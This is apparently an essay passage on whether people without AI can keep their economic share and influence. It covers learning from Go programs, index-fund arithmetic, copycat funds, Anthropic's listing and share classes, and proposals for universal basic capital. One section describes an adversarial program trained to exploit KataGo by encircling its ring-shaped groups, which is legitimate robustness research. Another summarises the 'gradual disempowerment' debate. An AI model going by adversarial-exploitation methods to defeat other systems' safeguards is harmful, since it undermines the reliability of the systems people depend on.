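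However, professionals did more than repeat memorized moves. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim, with two new co-authors, extended their work to more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. Decisions improved after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before became more common and more closely associated with good play. Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, cites the result in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) as a sign that the machine's creativity made people better players. The study says only that the programs may have led players to break with tradition, which in turn may have improved their decisions. Novelty can also rise while the corners grow more alike, because familiar corners can combine into a new position.

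### Teaching grandmasters an idea that has no name

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford tried to transfer concepts, which are more general than single moves, from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess purely by playing against itself. They searched its network for patterns of internal activity that separate the lines AlphaZero chooses from the lines it rejects. They kept a concept only if it went beyond what human games already contained and if a weaker version of the program improved after training on examples of it, which suggested that the concept was teachable.

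Four grandmasters, players who hold the highest title in chess, then took part in an experiment. They solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's play in those positions, and tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start. They had to infer the concepts from examples because nobody could put them into words.

Four grandmasters are a small sample, and some of the gain may come from practice with this type of puzzle. The test was also easier than a game in one important way, because the researchers had chosen every position to fit a concept, while in a game players have to notice for themselves when a concept applies. Still, the grandmasters did not just repeat moves they had seen. They seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's judgement and applied it to unfamiliar positions.

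*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, as a way to understand a machine's strategies well enough to steal them. The chess experiment is a small example, but it depended on full access to AlphaZero's network, which a competitor of its owner would not have. Some newer tools are meant to put the reasons for a move into words. The method in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* compares two candidate moves and looks for something that becomes true after only one of them. *AI Finds A Way* reports that some models can now justify their moves in English, but mentions faster human learning only as a possibility.

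### A trick that a machine found and an amateur played

People have also beaten top Go programs without being better at Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but ordinary amateurs could beat it.

The adversary's main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surround it from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost the whole group. A competent human would have seen the danger.

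Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method by studying these games. In early 2023 he played a KataGo-based program without computer help and won 14 games out of 15, which the best professionals could not have done by ordinary play.

It took a machine and a very large number of practice games to find the weakness. A person could then use it, but had to understand the idea well enough to adapt it, because the ring never forms in quite the same place twice. A group without capable AI can therefore gain a good deal from a single discovery, as long as somebody with AI makes and publishes it. Wang and his colleagues published theirs, but a rival who had found the same trick for profit would have had a strong reason to keep it secret.

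### How much imitation can carry

These cases suggest that a fixed action is the easiest thing to copy. The corner patterns, for example, spread through the whole profession within a few years. When the same situation comes up, a player can repeat the pattern without understanding it, although she will be in trouble if her opponent departs from the expected sequence.

A rule that fits many situations, like Pelrine's, is useful only if somebody discovers it and states it clearly, and if the user has enough skill to recognise where it applies. Pelrine was far weaker than KataGo but far stronger than a casual player, and a beginner with the same instructions would probably have failed.

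Concepts are even harder to copy, because they tell a player what to look for but not what to do. The only evidence here that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from four of the world's best players, who were taught by the machine's owners. The evidence that people can learn judgement in new situations is even weaker. Korean professionals showed no visible progress in the middle game even after more than two years with the study tools. The plans that an unassisted group could copy are therefore mostly those that break down into repeated actions or written rules.

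Secrecy can make even the simplest of these impossible. AlphaGo's moves were public but its evaluations were not, and professionals gained little from the moves alone. Negotiators and investors usually hide their moves too, so outsiders learn at most the outcome. People can still copy acts that can't be hidden, such as how a shop sets its prices.

What people have learned becomes less useful when their opponent changes. A good corner pattern in Go keeps its value until someone finds a better one, because the board stays the same. Pelrine's rule depended on a fault in a particular kind of program, and KataGo's developers began to train against it. Wang and colleagues could still exploit the weakness afterwards, but they again used a machine to find out how. A person who knew only the old version of the trick would have had to wait for their results.

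Copying also makes people predictable. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, said he used a program to predict his opponents' early moves as well as to improve his own. Being predictable does little harm in a Go corner, where a balanced pattern stays balanced when both sides know it, but it would be disastrous in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

Go is also well suited to imitation in other ways. Databases hold complete move records of professional games going back decades, every game has a clear result, and a strong program can score each decision within moments. Anyone with a good enough computer could run Leela Zero for free. By contrast, a small firm that wants to learn from a larger competitor has no list of the competitor's decisions, may wait years to see whether one of them paid off, and can't replay the market with a different choice.

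Apart from anything they copy, professional players are protected by a rule that they compete only with one another. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional broke this rule by asking a program for moves during an online match. Shin and colleagues compared that match with the 51 others of her career. Over her first 50 moves, her average gap to the machine was 1.02 points, 57% smaller than the 2.35 points in her other games. Years of study had reduced the average professional's gap in the opening by about 30%. The two figures come from different samples and slightly different measures, but they suggest that having the machine available during a game helps more than having learned from it.

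If tournaments allowed programs, a professional without one would lose to any amateur who had one, however well the professional had studied. Human players still win prize money because organisers ban programs, but that ban is harder to enforce online. In 2020, Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating, most often with an engine.

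## An investor without AI who holds the whole stock market

Unlike Go tournaments, stock markets allow programs to take part. Someone who buys a share may be buying it from a firm whose computers have studied the company far more closely than she could, and she will usually never learn who sold it. But she has an option that a Go player lacks, an index fund, which holds all the shares in a market index in proportion to their market value. Buying one takes no forecasting, and her return hardly depends on how clever the other investors are.

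### Sharpe's arithmetic

The American economist William Sharpe explained the reason in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), which sorts all the investors in a market into two groups. A passive investor holds every security in the same proportions as the market, so if one company makes up 3% of the market's value, it also makes up 3% of her portfolio. Everyone else is active, including hedge funds and individuals who pick a few shares.

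The market's return over any period is the average of all investors' returns, weighted by what each of them owned at the start. Let *R* be the market's return, *p* the fraction of the market that passive investors own, and *A* the average return of active investors. Before costs, passive investors earn exactly *R*, so

*R* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*A*,

and therefore *A* = *R*. Active investors as a group earn the market return, and one of them can beat it only if another falls short. After costs they earn less than passive investors on average, because they spend more on research and trading.

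Suppose a market is worth 100. Index holders own 40, AI-equipped traders own 30, and unassisted traders own 30. Over a year the market rises by 10%, and the AI-equipped traders earn 13%.

| Group | Start | Return | End | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index holders | 40 | 10% | 44.0 | 40.0% |
| AI-equipped traders | 30 | 13% | 33.9 | 30.8% |
| Unassisted traders | 30 | 7% | 32.1 | 29.2% |
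| Whole market | 100 | 10% | 110.0 | 100% |

The AI-equipped traders' extra 0.9 comes entirely from the unassisted traders. The index holders lose nothing, although they know no more about companies than the unassisted traders do. They also benefit when a listed company uses AI to raise its profits, because they own part of that company.

Sharpe described much the same situation long before capable AI existed. He wrote that professional investors as a group can beat index funds, but only if individual investors are "foolish enough" to pay for it with worse returns of their own.

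The unassisted traders may not notice that they are losing market share, because their wealth is still growing. If the index holders and the AI-equipped traders keep earning the same returns, the unassisted traders' wealth grows from 30 to about 54 in ten years, while their share of the market falls from 30% to 21%. These returns cannot continue indefinitely, because the AI-equipped traders would be taking a growing amount from a group whose share of the market is shrinking. The unassisted traders would earn only 4.3% in the eleventh year and would run out of shares in the 26th.

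They can also stop at any time by moving into an index fund. If all of them did so at the start, index holders would own 70 and traders with AI would own 30. The traders with AI could then trade only against one another. Some would do better than others, but their average return before costs would be 10%, however good their AI was.

Claims that AI-run funds beat the market may rest on the measurement errors that Sharpe lists. A comparison may leave out funds that closed after bad results, or count a small fund as heavily as a large one. Stock funds also often hold some cash, which makes them look good when share prices fall. Each of these errors can be made honestly, and each can make active investors seem to beat the market on average, which they cannot do.

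### The trades an index fund has to make

Sharpe's equation assumes that passive investors already hold the market at the start of the period and don't trade until it ends. Sharpe acknowledged in a footnote that when they do trade, they may have to pay active investors for a quick trade. Lasse Heje Pedersen argued in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) that such trades matter more than most readers of Sharpe had realised. Pedersen is a finance professor and a principal at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, so he has an interest in the reputation of active managers. He nonetheless calls the cheap index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance.

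The market changes because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, merge and disappear. Someone who wants to keep 1% of every company has to buy 1% of any new shares. Pedersen calculates that an investor who held all listed American shares in market proportions from 1926 to 2015 would have had an average turnover of 7.6% a year. New listings, later share issues, delistings and buybacks account for 5.3 percentage points of this. Most of the rest comes from events such as mergers, which may not require a trade.

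Better-informed investors can profit from these purchases. When a company first sells shares to the public, active investors ask for many shares if the price looks low and none if it looks high. An index investor who always asks for her proportional share gets less than she asked for in underpriced offerings, because demand is high, and has to buy the rest later at a higher price. In overpriced offerings she gets everything she asked for. New shares in the United States have been underpriced by 10–20% on average, and new listings add about 1.2% to the market each year. Taking 15% as the typical discount, Pedersen puts the index investor's disadvantage at about 0.18 percentage points a year. Later share issues by listed companies add about 0.06 points.

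Funds that follow a narrower index also lose money when the index changes. When the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, adds a company, its index funds need to buy the shares at about the same time. Other investors know this and buy first. Pedersen cites a study by Antti Petajisto, who found that shares joining the S&P 500 rose by an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day of the change, while shares leaving it fell by 15.1%. Petajisto estimated that this costs index investors at least 0.21–0.28 percentage points a year. For the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies with much more turnover, the figure is 0.38–0.77 points. The loss does not show in a fund's reported results, because the index itself adds shares at the high price and removes them at the low one.

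These losses recur every year, so they have the same effect as a growth gap. If index holders start with 40% of the market and lag its return by a quarter of a percentage point a year, they have about 37% after 30 years. That loss is much smaller than the unassisted traders' loss in the example. Better AI could increase these losses if it helps traders predict which companies will join an index. A fund that holds every listed share gives traders less to predict, because it doesn't wait for a committee to admit a company.

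An owner who never trades loses share much faster. In Pedersen's calculation, someone who bought the whole American stock market in 1926 and then did nothing owned only about 60% of it ten years later, because companies had issued new shares and other people had bought them with their savings. He could have bought many of those shares with his dividends, which averaged 4.2% a year, but people who live on their dividends can't do this. Index funds thus protect the share of people who can afford to leave their money in the market and add to it when companies issue new shares, but they don't make up for low savings.

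### What fast traders take from slow ones

Many people worry that very fast firms in computerised markets take a little from everybody. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured one version of this, called latency arbitrage. Suppose the price of a contract on American shares jumps in Chicago. For a tiny fraction of a second, standing offers to buy or sell related shares in London stay at the old price. Everyone can see that these offers are out of date, so the profit goes to whoever reaches the exchange first, unless the people who made the offers cancel them in time.

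Earlier researchers could not see these races properly because ordinary market records contain only orders that succeed. The three economists obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about shares in the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to traders who had arrived too late. A race appears in the data as several attempts to trade the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, with some succeeding and others failing.

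A share in one of the 100 largest companies typically had 537 races a day, and the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2, but together they were worth about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to roughly $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

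These races cost investors about 0.005% of the amount traded, averaged over all trading. For someone with £100,000 in an index fund that trades 7.6% of its holdings a year, that is 38 pence a year. Someone who trades £100,000 of shares every month would pay about £60 a year. Large investors who trade constantly have more reason to care, and the economists estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They conclude that ordinary households need not worry about the races when saving for retirement.

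The estimate covers only races to act on public information. It leaves out what a trader gains by understanding a company better than the person on the other side of the trade, where capable AI might help most. The data are also from 2015. But the index holder's loss is small mostly because she rarely trades, so even if skilled traders took twenty times as much per trade, her fund would lose less than £8 a year on £100,000.

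Exchanges could also remove the advantage of speed. They process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a lead of a millionth of a second can decide who gets a trade. If an exchange instead collected orders for a brief interval and matched them together, such a lead would rarely matter. Slow investors wouldn't need faster computers, but an exchange or a regulator would have to adopt the change, and the firms that profit from being faster have good reason to resist it.

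### Who pays for accurate prices

An index holder buys at the market price and relies on other people to have studied the companies. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why that work must be at least somewhat profitable. If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do it. Prices would then stop reflecting the facts, and research would become profitable again. The market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong often enough for research to cover its cost.

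Pedersen suggests that if every investor became passive, any company could sell shares at any price, because every fund would buy its proportional part without evaluating the company. After an initial boom, many of these companies would fail, investors would lose confidence, and even good companies would be unable to raise money. So index funds cannot completely replace active investors. He expects that as more money moves into index funds, the remaining active investors will find more mispriced shares, which will make research profitable again and stop the shift before all investors are passive.

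In the example, the AI-equipped traders help the index holders by moving prices towards what companies are worth. The index holders get those prices without paying for the research. If AI makes research cheaper and many firms can use it, they will compete away most of the easy profits, and prices should become more accurate. If only two or three firms had capable AI, they would face less competition and could keep larger profits from investors who have to trade with them, including index funds when the market issues new shares. Pedersen also expects the index holder's costs to rise if most investors become passive. An index fund is therefore safest when many well-informed investors compete with one another, even if its holders are not among them.

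### Copying the portfolio of a better investor

A more ambitious investor without AI might try to copy a successful fund. American law requires mutual funds, which pool the money of many small investors, to disclose their holdings. *Copycat Funds* (Frank, Poterba and colleagues, 2004) tested how well copying them would have worked in the 1990s, when funds had to report their holdings twice a year and could wait 60 days before doing so. The study's imaginary copycat funds bought each disclosed portfolio at the end of those 60 days and held it until the next one was disclosed, so their information was always between two and eight months old.

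In one sample, 20 large stock funds with high fees earned 8.94% before expenses over the six months after a disclosure, and their copycats earned 8.52%. The originals charged an average of 1.44% a year, while the researchers assumed that a copycat would cost 0.20%, as a cheap index fund did. After expenses, the copycats were ahead by 0.24 percentage points, which could be chance. In a broader sample of 100 large funds, the originals led by only 0.13 points before expenses, and the copycats led by a statistically significant 0.25 points after expenses.

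The delay reduced the copycats' returns. In the high-fee sample, the originals' lead before expenses was 0.05 points in the first month after the copycat updated its portfolio and 0.19 points in the sixth. The late copier in the first section fell behind only once, but a copycat fund can fall behind with each purchase, because a share that was cheap in January may no longer be cheap when the fund buys it in May. If the 0.42-point gap recurred every half-year, the copycat would lag by about 0.8 points a year before expenses. The copycats in this study made up for the delay only because they were so much cheaper to run.

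A later and larger study, *Better than the original?* (Verbeek and Wang, 2013), found that copycats did about as well as the funds they copied after trading costs and expenses. It also found that their relative success increased significantly after 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, began requiring funds to disclose their holdings every quarter. According to CXO Advisory, a site that summarises investment research, a 2010 draft of the study covered 3,046 American funds from 1985 to 2008 and found that the copycats outperformed by 0.02 points a month.

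Frank and colleagues found that copycats that updated their holdings once a year had a larger lead over the originals, after expenses, than those that updated twice a year. This was mainly because the originals' higher fees had longer to add up, so it doesn't mean that older information was better.

Matching the average fund is a modest achievement, since many studies have found that most active funds earn less than the index after expenses. An investor who copies a fund picked at random will probably do about as well as she would with an index fund, but with more effort. Verbeek and Wang found that copying funds with good recent results did better, beating the vast majority of mutual funds after costs. *Better Than the Original?* (Handley 2013), a summary for investment professionals, puts this at 90% of active funds and calls the method a cheap momentum strategy. Momentum means buying shares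 that have recently risen, and funds with good recent results naturally own many such shares. Some of the copycats' success may therefore come from a simple rule that anyone could apply rather than from the managers' judgement.

The copycats in these studies were hypothetical. Frank and colleagues assumed that theirs traded at listed prices, which leaves out the gap between buying and selling prices that real investors pay. Real copycats with a lot of money to invest would also push up the prices of the shares they wanted, and the original fund might disguise its holdings before reporting them. The University of Missouri's *MU Business Expert Suggests Tools to Help Investors Choose Successful Fund Managers* (2014), a press release about a study of actual managers, reports that those who copy others often fail. A real copier also has to decide whom to copy, which requires some of the judgement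 she hoped to avoid needing.

Copying an AI-equipped trader would probably be harder. An earlier version of the study by Frank and colleagues found that copycats fell further behind when the original fund traded more, because a report lists only one day's holdings. A quarterly list would reveal almost nothing useful about a machine that changes its positions every hour. A firm that trades only its own money has no fund investors to report to. Cheap research would also remove the copier's main advantage, since the copycats of the 1990s did better than the originals only because the originals spent so much.

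### Why richer households earn more

Rich and poor households earn different returns on their savings, which is surprising if an index fund lets anyone earn the market return. Two teams of economists have studied this gap using unusually complete records of household wealth, and their explanations differ.

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and Pistaferri, 2020) studied twelve years of Norwegian tax records. Richer people earned higher returns, partly because they put more of their money into risky assets, which pay more on average. But returns also differed between people who held the same kind of asset, and the same people tended to do well year after year. The paper attributes the lasting differences partly to risk and the size of people's holdings, and partly to financial knowledge and talent for business.

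*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020), a study of Sweden, puts more weight on risk. It estimated the return each household could expect from what it owned, and found that this rose with wealth mainly because richer households took more of the kind of risk that diversification cannot remove. Expected returns leave out luck and give less room to individual skill, whereas the Norwegian study measured the returns people actually received, which include the effects of luck and of how well they ran their own businesses. Together the studies suggest that risk explains much of the advantage of the rich, but they don't provide a single figure for how much is left for skill or access.

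Large investors have a similar advantage when they hire fund managers. Pedersen cites an estimate that managers who invest for institutions such as pension funds beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees and 0.42 after, while mutual funds sold to the public at best matched the market after fees. He thinks finding a good manager takes expensive research that large institutions can afford but small savers cannot. Capable AI might make that research cheaper for those who have it.

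A poor household may have good reasons to avoid the risk of holding shares. It needs money for next month's rent and cannot wait five years for prices to recover from a crash. Suppose it keeps half its savings in a bank account that pays 2% and half in an index fund. When the market rises by 10%, the household earns 6%. This is less than the 7% that the unassisted traders earned in the example, even though no better-informed trader has taken anything from the household. An AI adviser could tell the household to hold more shares, but the household would still have to pay the rent if the market fell.

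## What an index fund leaves out: private AI companies and shareholder votes

An index fund preserves its owner's share of publicly traded companies, but it usually leaves her with no say in how those companies behave. It also doesn't invest in private companies. If the most valuable AI companies stay private, or sell shares to the public but keep the votes, she could keep 40% of the stock market and still lose much of her influence.

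### Can people live off their investments?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI trying to seize power. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, disputes the economic part in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages either, all income would go to those owners, and their own AI could invest it for them. Davidson expects that wealth would then become very concentrated, but would still be owned by humans.

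Kulveit replied that this amounts to saying that everyone owns index funds and the state taxes AI. He doubted that anyone could index an economy during such a radical change. Property is also secure only while a state enforces it, and people may have little control over income that a state collects in their name. His example was Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The king now has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

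Davidson answered that he had more than index funds in mind. People's AI could choose investments for them, as venture capitalists do today, so the plan should fail only if the AI were badly misaligned. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf objected that it already fails for most people without any misalignment. Three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were all private at the time, so most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in them, and an AI adviser could not have changed that.

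American law lets private companies sell shares mainly to "accredited investors", people with high incomes, substantial wealth or certain professional qualifications. Another commenter pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they don't explain why AI would gain on humans. The person answering for Kulveit suggested that AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and build on their position. The commenter still saw no reason for these systems to outpace people with the same access and AI help.

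The discussion ended close to a narrower claim, that access rules favour people who may invest in the best private companies and have AI to advise them, at the expense of everyone else. This gives little support to the paper's thesis about humanity as a whole, but it is bad news for an unassisted person, who usually has neither advantage. She also has more to lose if she comes to depend on her savings. The person answering for Kulveit noted that a pensioner may starve if she loses her pension, whereas someone who can still work will not starve if she loses her savings.

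### What it costs to miss the private companies

Suppose the listed market is worth 100 and grows by 10% a year, while private AI companies are worth 10 and grow by 60% a year. An index fund investor owns 40 of the listed market's 100 and nothing else.

| Year | Listed companies | Private companies | Her holding | Her share of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 36.4% |
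| 1 | 110.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 121.0 | 25.6 | 48.4 | 33.0% |
| 3 | 133.1 | 41.0 | 53.2 | 30.6% |

She owns 40% of the listed market throughout, as follows from Sharpe's arithmetic, and her wealth grows by a third. But her share of the total falls from about 36% to about 31%, because the total includes a fast-growing part she was not allowed to buy.

The example overstates her loss if listed companies own part of the private ones. Let *q* be the private companies' fraction of all wealth and *s* the part of them that listed companies own. Her share is then

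40% × (1 − (1 − *s*)*q*).

Over the three years, *q* rises from 9.1% to 23.5%. If listed companies own a quarter of the private companies in addition to their other businesses, her share falls from 37.3% to 32.9%. She loses 4.4 percentage points instead of 5.8, which is a quarter less.

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) described two such stakes while Anthropic was still private. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, Anthropic also agreed to sell $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and several other companies alongside its public offering. An index holder who owned shares in these companies therefore owned a little of Anthropic before she could buy it directly, though $26 billion is less than 2% of what Anthropic was worth by then.

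A growth rate of 60% also describes companies that succeed. If half of the private companies by value went bankrupt in the first year and the rest grew by 60% a year, the private total after three years would be 20.5, and her share would fall only to 34.7%. An investor who cannot buy private shares also avoids the failures, and nobody knows in advance which companies will fail. The objection made on Kulveit's behalf therefore holds only if private companies do better as a group, after allowing for their extra risk, and the success of two or three famous ones doesn't establish that they do.

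If the private companies go public after the third year and her fund buys them in proportion, her share of wealth stops falling. She doesn't recover what she lost, because the fund pays the new, higher price. So a single generation of companies that grow in private and then list causes a one-time loss, like a fixed delay in copying. If there is always a new generation of private companies growing faster than the listed market, her share keeps falling.

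### Who had listed by December 2026

The rule that kept people from investing in the three AI developers matters less now because two of them are publicly traded. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest public offering in history. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

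OpenAI was still private in early December. In June it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), and it might list in 2027. Its value rose by nearly half in under a year, from roughly $850 billion in its March round, according to onvista's *Presse* (2026), to $1.25 trillion in its latest financing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Most savers could share in that increase only through listed companies with a stake in OpenAI.

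Anthropic's earlier investors made a similar gain. The company's last private valuation before June was $965 billion. About $105 billion of the $1.5 trillion was new money from the offering and the private sale, so the existing shares had gained roughly 45% before the public could buy any.

People who bought after the listing could do well or badly, depending on when they bought and sold. The first public trade was at $111.50, a third above the offer price. The shares then lost all of that gain and closed below $83 as late as 25 November, but by 3 December they had reached $121.04. Someone who bought at the opening price was down more than a quarter within a week and up 9% a week later. In an interview for The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the industry was in a bubble, but he also welcomed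 the listing because it would let more investors take part in AI's growth. If he is right on both points, some of those new investors will have bought at inflated prices.

### How soon an index fund buys a new company

Newly listed companies used to wait months before they could join the main indexes. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, changed its rule in May 2026. Under the procedure in Nasdaq's *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026), Nasdaq ranks a new company by its full market value at the end of its seventh trading day. If the company would be among the 40 largest in the index, it can normally join after 15 trading days. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives Anthropic's entry date as 21 December, about a month after its first day of trading.

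Faster entry reduces the growth that index holders miss, but it gives the market less time to settle on a price. When Nasdaq (2026) consulted investors about the rule, several individuals objected that index funds would have to put savers' money into unproven or overpriced companies. Their submissions were worded almost identically, which suggests a campaign, but Anthropic's first two weeks show why they were worried. Others wanted companies to enter even sooner, after five to ten days, but buying sooner isn't always cheaper. SpaceX shares fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the index in July, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100*.

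Joining an index also doesn't mean that a company's full value counts toward its weight. Founders, employees and early investors often keep most of the shares, and the "float" is the part that the public can trade. Nasdaq's *2026 NDX Changes FAQ* (2026) describes a rule that counts a company with a small float at no more than three times the value of that float. The shares sold in Anthropic's offering make up about 6% of the company. If they were its entire float, the index would count Anthropic at no more than about 17% of its full value, so a fund would hold about a sixth of what it would if every share counted.

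The cap keeps funds from bidding up the price of the few available shares. It also means the index holder acquires the rest of her proportional stake slowly, as insiders sell. If the company grows faster than the market in the meantime, she pays more for each later portion, much as she would have if the company had stayed private longer.

### Money without votes

Christiano's assumption is about flexible influence, which includes control of companies as well as money. A share normally gives its owner part of the profits and a vote on who runs the company. Index fund investors get their part of the profits, but in most funds the firm that manages the fund casts the votes. Some managers now let investors choose between a few voting policies. This gives investors back some influence, if shareholder votes can change how the company is run.

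Public shareholders generally can't sway votes at Anthropic. The company has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A, with one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions and no right to profits. All the Class A shares together have the other 49.9%, however many exist. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

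Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide. If they cannot form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, and the public's preference prevails. Another special share, Class T, lets a trust with up to five trustees elect most of the board. The trust has no financial stake, and its task is to make sure the company weighs the public benefit as well as profit.

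The founders' Class A holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. That is roughly a tenth of the company, yet the founders have more than half of the votes. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, but the Class F share would leave them in control even after that.

Suppose index funds held 40% of Anthropic's Class A shares and let savers decide how to vote them. Even if every saver agreed, they would have only about 20% of the votes and could lose every time. In a company with one vote per share, a united block of 40% would often win, because many small shareholders don't vote. Davidson makes the same point about strategy-stealing in general, that a minority can invest as the majority does and keep its fraction of the wealth, but cannot copy the strategy of outvoting everyone else.

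Arrangements like Anthropic's are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks new listings. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. Investors who accepted fewer votes therefore did not earn lower returns. Strong founders may have been able to demand the extra votes because investors were eager to buy their shares.

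Small savers lose power as a group when they don't hold the votes, although a single saver with a few thousand dollars never had any real power over a large company. Shareholders with enough votes could, for example, press an AI company to sell its best systems to everyone on the same terms, which might matter more to people without AI than a higher dividend. Without those votes, they have to hope that the founders and trustees want the same thing, or persuade a government to require it.

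### Giving people capital

The remaining problem is that many people have no savings to put in an index fund, and if AI replaced their work, they would lose the wages they could save from. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways a state could support such people once machines can do all jobs, including physical ones. They rank the proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces their income.

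A universal basic income gives everyone cash, but citizens can still influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them, and a company may move abroad. A sovereign wealth fund invests for the state, giving it votes as a shareholder and dividends wherever the company operates. Under "universal basic capital", people own the shares themselves, so they receive the dividends and can vote directly. They still have little control if the shares come without votes or, like Anthropic's Class A, with votes that cannot win.

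The most extreme proposal in the essay would also give each citizen a device that can shut down or even destroy some valuable piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be extremely dangerous. They include it because it would replace the strike, which people cannot use if nobody needs their work. Workers can stop production by staying at home, and this power may be one reason why democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution.

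In Mohseni's model, a threat to do a fixed amount of damage becomes less effective as AI output grows. Switches on a constant fraction of all machines would avoid this, because the damage they could do would grow with the economy. But new machines would need switches too, and their builders would have a strong incentive to leave the switches out.

Trammell and Ho also give reasons to worry less. Every rich country already supports large numbers of people whose work has little market value, including the old and the disabled, and this support could continue indefinitely. Wealthy people pay taxes partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes those who don't. But pensions are weak evidence about how a state would treat a whole population whose labour it no longer needed, because old people vote and most workers expect to grow old.

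Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why the state might need to give people shares rather than cash they could use to buy shares. First, people might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Second, widespread ownership protects everyone, including people who would not have paid for that protection themselves, from a few very powerful owners. Third, large investors may get better terms. If only large investors can buy into private companies, a national fund could make investments that are closed to individual citizens.

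Davidson sketches a version of universal basic capital in which the state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and live only on the returns. This would provide an income without a new political decision every year, but it would not preserve their share of the market. Suppose the people on this scheme own 40 of a market worth 100, capital returns 10% a year, and they spend the whole return while the owners of the other 60 reinvest theirs. After ten years the first group still has 40 and the second has about 156, so the first group's share has fallen from 40% to 20%. Even if its members could afford to reinvest half of their returns, their share would still fall to about 30%. Very rich owners can reinvest nearly all of their returns, because they couldn't spend a tenth of their wealth every year.

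## Anthropic's office marketplace: people with stronger and weaker agents

An index fund investor never has to negotiate, because other people's trading has already set the price. Someone who sells a car, rents a flat or supplies parts to a factory often has to negotiate within a range of prices that both sides would accept, where every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. If only one side has capable AI, the other can't avoid negotiating by accepting a market average, as the index fund investor does.

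Most tests of AI negotiators use imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones. The company ran it in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and published it the following April. Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals in the office chat program without consulting the employees.

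### One market, run four times

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, and nobody knew who had which. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

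| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
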